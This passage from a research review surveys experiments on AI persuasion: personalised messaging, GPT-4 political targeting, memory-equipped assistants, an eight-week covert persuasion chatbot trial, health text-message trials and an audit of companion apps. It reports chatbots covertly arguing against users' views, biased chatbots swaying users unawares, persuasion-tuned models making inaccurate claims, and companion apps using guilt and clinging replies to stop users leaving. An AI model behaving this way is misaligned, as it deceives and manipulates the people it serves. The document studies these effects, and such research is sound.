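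Switching channels might help because the second channel makes up for the weaknesses of the first. Video makes events more believable, for example, and text lets people check a figure at their own pace. Switching might also do harm, because a chatbot that suddenly telephones could seem intrusive and provoke the reactance that Brehm described. An experimenter could test this by assigning people to text only, speech only, a switch at a random moment or a switch at a moment the program chooses, with the same total time for everyone. Switching is worth having only if it beats the better single channel. If the program's choice of moment does no better than a random one, any benefit comes from variety, which a human persuader can also supply by following a visit with a letter.

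## Experiments on personalised messages

A persuader who knows something about a person can tailor both the message and the channel to them. Salespeople can prepare only a limited number of pitches, but a large language model can write a different message for each of millions of people at very little cost.

Researchers use the word "personalisation" for at least four practices:

- Using facts about the person, such as a name, age, job or political party.
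- Matching the message to the person's personality, for example by advertising a holiday to extraverts as a party and to introverts as a rest.
- Repeating the strategies that have worked on the person before. The record of these is what Fogg called a persuasion profile.
- Adapting during a conversation, for example by answering an objection that the person has just raised.

Targeting by age, persuasion profiles and chatbots need very different data. A campaign can buy a list of voters' ages, but a persuasion profile takes many encounters to build, and a chatbot can answer an objection without any stored data. Evidence that one method works is therefore weak evidence that the others do.

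### How a persuasion profile works

In an interview with Affective Design, Fogg used Amazon as an example. Amazon shows him a new book and he buys it, so its database records that novelty motivates him. Later he buys another book after Amazon tells him that his friend Trevor recommended it, and the database adds that recommendations from credible friends motivate him too. Amazon can use either appeal in future sales, and Fogg thought it could also sell the record to politicians or estate agents.

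Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, divide the work of personalising messages into identification, representation and measurement. Roughly, a system has to recognise the same person on each visit, keep track of which strategy each message represents, and measure what the person does next.

The system can update its estimates simply. Suppose customers accept one offer in ten on average, whatever the appeal. The system could start each new customer with an imaginary record of 2 purchases from 20 offers for every appeal, so that a few real results don't change the estimates too much. If a customer then ignores five offers of new books, the estimate for novelty falls to 2 in 25, or 8 per cent. If she buys two of five books that a friend recommended, the estimate for recommendations rises to 4 in 25, or 16 per cent. The system now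 uses recommendations more often, but it should still try novelty occasionally, in case the early results were luck or her tastes have changed.

Learning is slow when purchases are rare. By the usual statistical standards, a shop would need nearly 700 offers of each kind to tell an appeal that works 10 per cent of the time from one that works 15 per cent. It can act on weaker evidence, but if it makes only a few offers a month, its estimates for any one customer will stay uncertain for years. It can learn faster from frequent responses such as clicks, or by using the records of similar customers.

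Fogg's example also doesn't show that the appeal made him buy Trevor's book, because he may have bought it for being a better book. To measure the appeal's effect, the shop has to vary the appeal at random while keeping the book the same.

A system can start from a questionnaire instead of purchases. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* distinguishes explicit profiles, which come from questionnaires about people's tendency to comply with each strategy, from implicit ones, which come from their behaviour. A questionnaire lets the system start personalising quickly, but only if people fill it in and know what persuades them.

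Kaptein's experiments suggest that profiles can work. He and van Halteren used them to choose email reminders in a field trial with 1,129 people, and reported that this made the reminders more effective. *E-Commerce Shopping Motivation and the Influence of Persuasive Strategies* summarises another of his studies, in which people who received tailored messages cut down on snacks significantly more than people who didn't receive them.

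Later systems keep more detailed records. *Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm* describes a virtual coach for people who want to stop smoking and become more active. It can appeal to authority, the person's existing commitments or what most people do. It can also ask for a concrete plan or make no attempt to persuade. The coach takes the person's current state into account, so the best choice can differ from day to day. A fixed profile would miss these differences. *MERIT* (2026) describes an AI agent that sells insurance to simulated customers. It tracks each customer's trust, price sensitivity and readiness to decide, and after every turn of the conversation it updates its record of which strategies are working. Success with simulated customers doesn't establish that the same record would help with real ones.

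### Health leaflets and Facebook advertisements

Health researchers tested tailored messages long before chatbots could write them. A typical program asked smokers about their habits and printed a leaflet based on the answers. In 2007, Seth Noar and colleagues pooled 57 studies of tailored print materials and found an average correlation of 0.07 between receiving them and changing behaviour. This is equivalent to about 0.15 standard deviations, which is small but useful for something as cheap as a leaflet. The result also depended on what the comparison group received. If that group received no leaflet, the difference may have come from receiving a leaflet rather than from the tailoring.

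In 2017 the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues reported field experiments on Facebook that tested advertisements tailored to personality. The experiments involved over 3.5 million people, according to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*. The researchers predicted whether users were extraverted or open to new experiences, then showed them advertisements that either matched or didn't match those traits. The matching advertisements produced up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. These are relative increases, and few people who see an online advertisement buy anything.

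Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software might have produced the difference. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that even when an advertiser aims two advertisements at the same audience, the platform shows each one to the mix of users its algorithm selects for that advertisement. If one goes mostly to keen shoppers and the other mostly to people who rarely buy online, the first will sell more even if the wording makes no difference.

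In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agree that such algorithms can threaten field studies, but argue that they are unlikely to explain these results. One point in their favour is that an algorithm that found better customers for one advertisement should have helped it with both extraverts and introverts, whereas the reported benefit depended on matching the advertisement to the audience. But a platform can also optimise separately for each pairing of advertisement and audience, so the experiments can't rule out the objection.

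Showing people the messages directly avoids this problem. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found in two studies that political advertisements worked better when they suited the reader's personality. Two further studies examined whether AI could write and check such advertisements automatically on a large scale. For *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT wrote messages to fit psychological profiles. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, these had more influence than messages that weren't personalised. Both results are encouraging for personality matching, but much of this research asks people how persuasive they find a message, and people can find an advertisement appealing without changing their minds.

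### When people respond alike

As with channels, matching helps only if people respond differently to the same message, and the persuader also has to know who needs which message. Suppose a campaign has an economic argument and a moral argument for the same policy, and the public consists of two equal groups. The table gives the invented effect of each argument, in points on a 100-point scale.

| | Groups respond much alike | Groups respond very differently |
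|---|---|---|
| Economic argument: effect on group 1 / group 2 | 9 / 7 | 14 / 2 |
| Moral argument: effect on group 1 / group 2 | 6 / 8 | 1 / 13 |
| Average if everyone gets the economic argument | 8 | 8 |
| Average if everyone gets the argument that suits them | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Average if the campaign guesses wrong for one person in four | 8 | 10.5 |

When the groups respond similarly, perfect targeting gains only half a point, and guessing wrong for one person in four eliminates that gain. Targeting is still worthwhile despite these mistakes if the groups respond very differently.

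Political messages tend to affect people in similar ways whatever their demographic traits, according to research reviewed by Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. The same review cites a large study in which targeting did give an advantage, but only on some issues. For charity appeals, *Persuasion for Good* (2019) reports signs that different strategies suit people with different personalities and moral values, though it cautions against reading too much into a small dataset.

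The example also assumes that the campaign can use only one argument. A longer message could include both, so the campaign would not have to guess which one to use.

### GPT-4 with a voter's details

Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether messages written by GPT-4 were more persuasive when tailored to the reader. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten details of the kind that campaigns can find in voter databases, including age, education, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four political issues. Some participants read a message based on one to nine of their own details, some read one based on false details, and some read a generic one. A control group read nothing.

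The generic messages moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points, the correctly targeted ones by 4.83 and the falsely targeted ones by 3.12. The difference between the generic and correctly targeted messages could be due to chance, but the falsely targeted messages did significantly worse than the generic ones. Each additional detail used in targeting added about 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

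On two issues, correctly targeted messages persuaded less than generic ones, which the average doesn't show. Targeted messages moved opinion on sanctions against China by 7.29 points, compared with 11.94 for generic ones, and opinion on support for NATO by 5.62 points, compared with 8.37. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may have little to do with the reader's personal traits, or that GPT-4 may have misjudged what people with those traits believe. It may also have written for a stereotype, as if all Democrats of a certain age thought the same. Because the messages were limited to 200 words, each sentence aimed at a stereotype also left less room for arguments that might have worked on anybody.

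Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, got a similar result with about 3,700 Americans. The topic was immigration for half of them and teachers expressing their political views in class for the other half. A generic GPT-4 message, a targeted one and two kinds of conversation all moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear differences between them. The researchers had another model summarise the main argument of each text, and the summaries for the generic and targeted messages largely overlapped, so GPT-4 had changed the presentation more than the argument.

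### When the AI has its opponent's data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is sometimes taken to show the opposite. The researchers held 600 online debates of about ten minutes each, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

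Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher (95 per cent confidence interval 26.0 to 160.7) when the opponent was GPT-4 with the data than when it was a human without the data. This means that GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive.

That comparison changes two things at once, since the winner was a machine and also had personal data. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original paper reported that this difference was statistically significant, but the researchers had made a calculation error. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) puts the gain in odds at 48.7 per cent, with a confidence interval from −2.9 to 127.6 per cent, so personalisation may have helped a great deal or not at all.

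The personal data didn't detectably help the human debaters, who did slightly worse with it than without it, though the estimate is imprecise (−42.2 to 23.0 per cent). A person who learns an opponent's age and party a few minutes before a debate may not know how to use them, or may not have time. A machine may well be better than people at using such facts, even if they add little to its performance. But machines don't always need such facts to persuade better than people. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that language models outperformed humans in charity appeals across levels of personalisation.

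### Personalisation against other improvements

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gives the best estimate of the effect of personal data, because it is much larger than the other studies and compares personalisation with other ways to make an AI more persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 versions of AI models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model, its instructions, its training and whether it had information about the participant.

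They personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the participant's own explanation of it, into the AI's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that included this information along with nine further details, such as age, party and how much the issue mattered to the person.
- They used the same information in a reward model, a second model that scored a dozen or more possible replies at each turn so that the system could send the most promising one.

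Personalisation made conversations more persuasive by an average of 0.43 points. None of the three methods added more than 1 point in any experiment.

| Change to the AI | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, all three methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Reward model for persuasion, added to open-source models | 2.32 |
| Reward model for persuasion, added to leading commercial models | 0.63 |
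| Instructions to give facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |

The last row reflects differences in post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. In most of these comparisons, post-training and instructions clearly matter more than personalisation, but for commercial models the reward model added hardly more than personalisation did.

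The gain from personalisation is small but probably real, since the confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.64 points. The average conversation moved opinion by about 9 points, so personalisation made it roughly 5 per cent more effective. An organisation that already has the data might use it to gain half a point, since adding it to the AI's instructions costs almost nothing. Buying the data is harder to justify when one sentence telling the AI to use facts gains five times as much.

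Telling the newer GPT-4o to rely on information reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal data moved opinion by 15.9 points, but almost 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate.

### Adapting during the conversation

An AI without stored data about people can still learn about them by talking to them. Someone who opposes a new railway because of the noise will probably say so, and the AI can respond to that concern. The 0.43 points therefore measure what prior information adds when the AI is already adapting during the conversation, which may be much less than the full value of personalisation.

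*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that conversation was more persuasive than a static message, by 41 per cent with GPT-4o and 52 per cent with GPT-4.5. The effect was about 10 points for a conversation and 7 for a 200-word message. The 3-point difference is a rough upper limit on the effect of adaptation, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and so also gave participants more text and more facts.

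About a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. In the later contest with expert persuaders, about 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. Neither result shows whether the effects of personalised arguments last longer than those of general ones.

Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from conversation, but their experiments could easily have missed one of the same relative size as the 41 and 52 per cent benefits. Their messages moved opinion by only about 3 points, so such a benefit would have been about 1.5 points, and the experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more.

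The British experiments also tested two strategies that depend on understanding the listener. In deep canvassing, the AI draws out the person's views before it argues. In moral reframing, it presents the position in terms of the person's own values. Both did significantly worse than telling the AI to be as persuasive as it could. An AI that spends its first few turns asking questions has fewer left for arguments, and participants could leave after two turns.

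Adapting a message's tone may also persuade less than it seems to. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to signals from the listener's body, cites experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality while it asked for donations. These changes affected trust and empathy but didn't consistently affect how much people gave.

An experimenter could isolate the effect of adaptation by giving the AI a fixed set of arguments for each topic. For half of the participants, the AI would choose the next argument based on what they had just said, and for the other half it would use the same set in random order. Both groups would receive the same number of facts in the same time.

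### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Personalised messages look most effective when they are compared with mismatched ones. On support for NATO, for example, Hackenburg and Margetts's correctly targeted messages had an effect of 5.62 points, against 0.96 for the falsely targeted ones, but the generic message had a larger effect than either. Without the generic message as a comparison, the study would have suggested that personalisation helped on that issue.

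Some studies have no suitable comparison group. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes four experiments by Lin and colleagues on political persuasion. In the first three, every participant talked to a chatbot that had information about their political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. The fourth experiment added a group whose chatbot didn't personalise its answers, and there was no significant difference between the personalised and non-personalised groups.

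The kind of data used to personalise a message may matter too. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who worked on the ChatGPT messages matched to psychological profiles, argued in response to Hackenburg and Margetts's result that simple demographics were the wrong thing to target. A woman who doesn't think of herself mainly as a Midwesterner or a graduate has no reason to be moved by an argument written for Midwestern graduates. Personality or moral values might be better targets. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answer that party, race and age do shape political attitudes, and that these are the data campaigns have. They also note that their experiment measured changes in attitude directly, unlike several of the studies cited against them.

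Demographic data are easier to get, but personality may be a better guide to what appeals to people. However, the studies that found an advantage for personality also tend to use different outcomes and topics, so the type of data may not explain their better results. To find out, an experiment would have to personalise messages on the same issues with each kind of data and measure changes in opinion in the same way.

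Message length could explain some of the remaining differences. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. A debater with so little room has to pick one argument, so a hint about which one could be valuable. The AI that beat the expert debaters made so many factual claims that at least one probably suited any listener. Making many arguments may therefore substitute for knowing which one to use. If so, personal data should help most in short formats such as text messages and advertisements, and least in long conversations. An experiment that varied both message length and the use of personal data could test this, and it would also show whether the more promising results for advertisements come from their brevity.

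Personalisation can also change how an argument sounds without improving it. Yazan and colleagues tested this on 407 people, using the example of a fictional city, Harborview, that was planning flood barriers. Participants read expert advice on a risk budget, then talked to one of several assistants built on GPT-5.4 that argued against it. All the assistants used the same arguments, but some explained them through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and some were warm, with praise and emojis.

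The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Using the participant's background made the assistant less persuasive, as did warmth, but an assistant that did both was about as persuasive as the plain one. In every version, most of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, and the differences in persuasion had no detectable effect on these decisions. Participants had no prior opinions about Harborview, so the assistant had no particular objection to find and answer. The personalised assistant also told participants that it would explain things based on their background, and a subtler version might have reduced persuasion less.

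### Assistants that remember

By 2026, commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude could store information about their users between conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of this on 992 people, who each discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another group's had a description based on a long questionnaire about their personality, life events and hobbies, and the third group's had neither.

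Compared with the control group, participants who used the two personalised chatbots rated them as much more personal, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations. But they felt no closer to their chatbots than the control group did, and were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from an AI in a final task. Closeness grew over the week by about the same amount in all three groups.

After the first session, both groups with personalised chatbots reported being less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the control group, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it intrusive to be known so soon. This can't fully explain the result, because the chatbot with a memory had no stored information about users in the first session. But it had the same instructions on how to personalise as the chatbot with the questionnaire, and these may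 have made its manner less welcome. By the fifth day, the gap for the questionnaire group had shrunk by about half.

In exploratory analyses, people whose chatbot remembered them accepted slightly more of the AI's *plausible* suggestions in the final task, by 0.17 standard deviations. The number of personal details they revealed also grew faster from day to day. Both results need another test. If the second one holds up, memory would help a system collect the data it needs for personalisation, even if each piece of data adds little.

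The chatbots in this experiment gave advice rather than arguing for a position, and five sessions are a short history. A more realistic test of today's assistants would recruit people who have used one for months and would share their records. The assistant would argue for the same position with access to the user's own history, a stranger's history or no history. The group with no history is essential because a stranger's history could make the assistant less persuasive, and the user's own history would then look helpful even if it had no effect.

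Months of conversation could also solve the bookshop's problem of slow learning, because someone who consults an assistant twenty times a day reacts to more of its suggestions in a month than most customers do to a shop's offers in years. But most of those reactions would be to help the person had asked for, and the explanations someone likes when learning to cook may not be the ones that would change their vote.

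## Trials of repeated and ever-present influence

Persistence and ubiquity are the two items on Fogg's list that a single session can't test. With only one attempt at persuasion, nobody learns whether a second would have helped. Participants also have no chance to start ignoring the device or turn it off, as people often do after repeated prompts.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments measure only acceptance, because researchers pay participants to sit through the message. In one of the paper's own experiments of this kind, with 5,267 participants, the chatbot typically wrote only 281 words to each person it tried to persuade, but it did about as well as the human persuasion it was compared with. Over weeks of ordinary life, people may never receive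 the message, or they may receive it so often that it stops working.

Repetition might also make people more willing to return to an AI. In two experiments from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. But they chose immediately afterwards, so the choice may have reflected only their most recent experience. The researchers therefore ran a month-long experiment with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI every day, some about personal matters, some about other topics and some about whatever they liked. If such a preference lasts, a machine that people use daily will have more chances to influence them.

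### Eight weeks of covert argument

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persistence in politics by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups:

- One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot covertly argued against the view that the user had held at the start.
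- A control group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining group also used an unmodified chatbot, and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

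Participants in the open-conversation group could change their minds about this policy when an AI argued with them directly. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations, or 9 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, which is close to the average that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found across hundreds of British issues. This makes the weak result much more informative, because it is hard to attribute to fixed opinions about the policy or unusually stubborn participants.

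The covert chatbot may have had no effect at all. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of nearly 0.09 standard deviations either way. Its true effect could then be anything from zero to about a third of the open conversation's effect. (Adjusting for people's initial opinions would narrow that range.)

Friestad and Wright's model and Fogg's advice to designers both suggest that covert persuasion should work well. The groups in the experiment differed in how much argument they encountered as well as in whether they knew about the persuasion attempt, so the result doesn't refute this. But any benefit from hiding the attempt was far too small to make up for whatever other disadvantages the covert chatbot had.

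### Rare exposure or weak persuasion

An average shift of 0.034 standard deviations could arise in very different ways. If one participant in ten raised the policy with the chatbot, and each of them moved by 0.34 standard deviations, covert argument would be about as powerful as open argument, but rare. The average would be the same if every participant raised the policy several times and moved by only 0.034, in which case covert argument would be common but weak.

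The averages are the same in both cases, so answering the question requires counting from the chat logs how many participants raised the policy, how often they did so, and how much the chatbot wrote about it in reply. People who bring up economic policy with a chatbot probably care more about it than people who don't, so comparing them with everybody else would be misleading. A fairer comparison would use the control group's logs to find people who raised the same policy and got an ordinary answer.

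Another experiment gives some reason to suspect that rare exposure affected Kalla's result. According to the University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views*, Jillian Fisher, Katharina Reinecke and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans to make political decisions with help from either the ordinary ChatGPT or a version with a liberal or conservative bias. Members of both parties leaned towards the bias of the version they used. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* adds that the researchers hadn't told them the chatbot might be biased. A chatbot can therefore influence people covertly when they have a political task, which makes the subject unavoidable, but Kalla's participants had no such task.

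*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), the paper on that experiment, also cites evidence that long exposure to biased newspapers and news channels affects people's decisions. Repetition can evidently work in politics. But people who watch a partisan channel every evening see political content each time, whereas someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets might go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy, even though the chatbot is available all day.

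Each exposure may also have persuaded people only weakly. An argument placed in an answer to another question has to be fairly short to go unnoticed, and in the contests with debaters, much of the AI's lead came from how much text it could deliver. Some of the covert arguments may have been weeks old by the end of the trial, when the open conversation was still recent. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, only about two-fifths of a conversation's effect remained after a month.

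Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is a good objection to estimates that multiply the effect of a paid conversation by the number of chatbot users. How reassuring it is depends on why the covert chatbot had so little effect. If exposure was rare, the chatbot's owner could have it bring up the policy unprompted, or argue about hundreds of policies instead of one, although users would then be more likely to notice. If each exposure had little effect, more exposures might not add much.

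### Text messages for people who want to stop smoking

Health researchers have tested repeated messages for much longer, usually on people who want to change. In txt2stop, a British trial published in 2011, close to 3,000 smokers received text messages to help them quit, while a control group received texts unrelated to quitting. *Effectiveness of a text-messaging-based smoking cessation intervention ("Happy Quit")* gives the six-month results, which the trial's researchers checked with biochemical tests. Of the smokers who received help, 10.7 per cent had abstained continuously, compared with 4.9 per cent of the control group.

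*Comparing the Efficacy of an Identical, Tailored Smoking Cessation Intervention* reports slightly lower figures for the same trial, 9 and 4 per cent, from an analysis by intention to treat, which keeps people in the group they were originally assigned to. On either set of figures, the messages roughly doubled the number of people who quit, producing one extra non-smoker for every 17 to 20 people who received them. Both groups received texts, so the difference must have come from the messages' content or schedule, not just from being contacted.

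Other trials have found smaller benefits. A review of twelve trials of mobile phone programmes by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, found that 1 in 11 smokers had quit after six months with text messages, compared with 1 in 18 without a programme, or one extra non-smoker for every 28 people. All twelve trials stopped at six months, so they can't show how many were still not smoking a year later.

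Long trials also lose participants, and the result can depend on what researchers assume about people who stop replying. *Effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions among adults* describes a trial of personalised texts with 1,705 smokers. By one measure, the messages produced 17 extra non-smokers per 1,000 people at six months, with a range from 21 fewer to 62 more. The figure rose to 76 when the researchers assumed that people who stopped replying were still smoking, or still not smoking, as they had last reported. The higher figure is more doubtful, because people who report quitting and then start smoking again may well be too embarrassed to reply.

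The benefit may also fade. *Mobile Phone–Based Interventions for Smoking Cessation Among Young People*, a meta-analysis, found that young people who received texts were 1.90 times as likely as a control group to have abstained continuously after one month, 1.64 times as likely after three months and 1.35 times as likely after six. Continuous abstinence falls in any group as people relapse, but a falling ratio means that people who quit with the help of texts relapsed faster than people who quit without them. The estimates are imprecise (the confidence intervals are 1.29 to 2.81 at one month and 1.04 to 1.76 at six), so the fall could be partly or wholly due to chance.

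### Randomising every prompt

A trial like txt2stop assigns each person to a group once. It can show that a whole programme of messages works, but not which messages did the work, or whether the fiftieth did as much as the first. A micro-randomised trial can, because it randomises each message separately. It has four steps:

1. The researchers choose decision points, which are moments when the app might send a prompt, such as five set times a day.
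2. At each decision point, the app decides at random whether to send one.
3. A sensor records what the person does soon afterwards, such as the number of steps walked in the next half hour.
4. The researchers compare the moments that followed a prompt with the moments that didn't. They can do this separately for each week, each type of prompt, or different circumstances such as weather.

The first trial of HeartSteps, an app that suggests short bouts of activity, used this design. Predrag Klasnja and colleagues reported it in 2019. Their 44 participants each had five decision points a day for six weeks, which makes about 9,000 small experiments. Each person supplies moments with and without a prompt, so differences between fit and unfit people matter much less than in an ordinary trial.

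At the start of the trial, a suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by 66 per cent, or 167 steps. Over all six weeks, the average increase was only 14 per cent, or 35 steps, and just missed statistical significance. The effect must therefore have been close to zero for much of the trial. Suggestions to go for a walk had a larger effect than average, while suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had no detectable effect.

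This design measures short-term effects well but is less good at showing whether people end up healthier. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* is the plan for a trial that counts the steps heart patients take in the three hours after each decision point. The trial has no control group for long-term effects, so the researchers can only compare each patient's total in one phase with the total in another. This is a limitation because prompts can change when people are active without increasing how much they do overall. Someone who walks round the block at noon because of a prompt on his phone may skip his usual evening walk.

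HeartSteps II extended the design to a year. According to *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, participants first wore an activity tracker for a week without the app to measure their normal activity. They then had the app for twelve months, during which it kept randomising suggestions to walk, suggestions to sit less and motivational messages. Every participant received the app, so this trial also has no control group for long-term effects.

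A year is long enough for many people to lose interest, which complicates the analysis. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* used data from ten HeartSteps II participants, chosen partly because less than 40 per cent of their main data was missing. That makes sense for a detailed model of how engagement and walking affect each other, but it leaves out many of the people on whom persistence failed, those who stopped wearing the tracker or answering questions.

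### Why prompts stop working

Habituation is the obvious explanation for the fading effect in HeartSteps, but people may also have found the suggestions irritating. Or the app may have succeeded in teaching them to walk without prompts. Any of these would shrink the difference between moments with and without a prompt.

The number of steps people take without a prompt helps to distinguish these explanations. If people have acquired the habit, that number should rise to match the number they take after a prompt. If they have started ignoring the app, the number they take after a prompt should fall back to its old level. A researcher who looks only at the difference between the two numbers could mistake a success for a failure.

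Other trials of activity prompts also suggest that effects fade, but these trials are small. *A Theory-Informed, Personalized mHealth Intervention for Adolescents (Mobile App for Physical Activity)* measured teenagers' heart rates 30 minutes after a prompt, as a sign of whether they had become active. The increase in heart rate was statistically significant in the second week but had disappeared by the third. Only 17 teenagers contributed to this result, and the published figures imply a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase. A standard two-sided test would not have found a significant effect in any week.

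*Print versus a culturally-relevant Facebook and text message delivered intervention* reports an eight-week pilot trial with African American women. Average daily steps were fairly stable for six weeks, then fell in the last two. The Facebook and text programme did no better than printed materials, which can't prompt people at the right moment.

In *An Internet-Based Virtual Coach to Promote Physical Activity Adherence in Overweight Adults*, people who had the coach averaged 6,943 steps a day in the first part of the trial and 7,024 in the last. The coach's apparent benefit comes from the comparison with the control group, whose average fell from 7,174 steps to 6,149. The coach seems to have prevented a decline of about a thousand steps a day. However, only 57 people had complete data, and when the researchers included people with gaps in their records, the differences between the groups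 were no longer significant.

### Whose goal it is

The health programmes mostly remind people of something they already want to do, while Kalla's covert chatbot tried to change what people thought. Fogg's laboratory also tended to use reminders in its work on phones and other handheld devices. Stanford mediaX's *Persuasion Through Mobile Devices and Operant Conditioning via Interactive Technology* describes projects that used reminders, visualisation and tracking to get people to drink more water, sleep better and be more active, goals most people already accept.

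Repetition suits reminders because the problem they address keeps coming back. A smoker who resists a cigarette on Monday will want one again on Tuesday, so the same message can still help. But repeating the case for a policy to someone who has already rejected it gives them no new reason to agree, although a different argument might.

People are also likely to tolerate more repetition when they have asked for it. A smoker who signs up for texts can regard them as his own plan and can cancel them, so they threaten his freedom less than an uninvited campaign would. When a message is unwelcome, people can leave or not reply if the persuader argues openly, while a covert persuader has to wait for the subject to come up and keep its remarks brief.

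This explanation fits the evidence, but the trials can't prove it. The trials of smoking texts and covert political arguments differ in frequency, openness, length and what the researchers measured. Quitting smoking is also much harder than changing an answer in a survey, so 6 points in one trial can't be compared directly with 1 point in the other. None of these trials sent people *open* political arguments every day for eight weeks, a test that would show whether persistence can change minds when exposure is guaranteed.

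These trials also do not compare a machine's persistence with a person's. They mostly compare messages with no messages, unrelated messages or printed materials. A nurse who sent the same texts at the same times might do as well or better, but somebody would have to pay her. The evidence from txt2stop therefore supports the claim that machines can make persistent support cheap, but it is little evidence of whether they provide it better than people do.

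### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Some software works against what its users have just said they want. Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or characters to talk to, and many make more money the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users say goodbye.

In three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent included a farewell from the user, and the share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. An app that responds to farewells will therefore have the most chances to do so with its most engaged users.

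The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user in six popular apps, 200 times per app. After four exchanges, it sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now", and they recorded the reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies were emotionally manipulative by the researchers' definition. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, demanding an answer and describing physical restraint. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, produced no such replies.

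These replies came after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship. The audit can't show whether anybody intended them. A company may have designed its chatbot to keep people talking, or a language model may have imitated a clingy character from fiction. This makes little difference to the user who is trying to leave, but it matters for Fogg's definition, which requires an intention to persuade.

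To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered either neutrally or with one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the results of both experiments.

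| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

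All five manipulative replies kept people longer than a neutral reply did. The promise of one more thing worked best, keeping them six times as long. This is 82 extra seconds, which is not much for one evening but could add up for someone who says goodbye every night.

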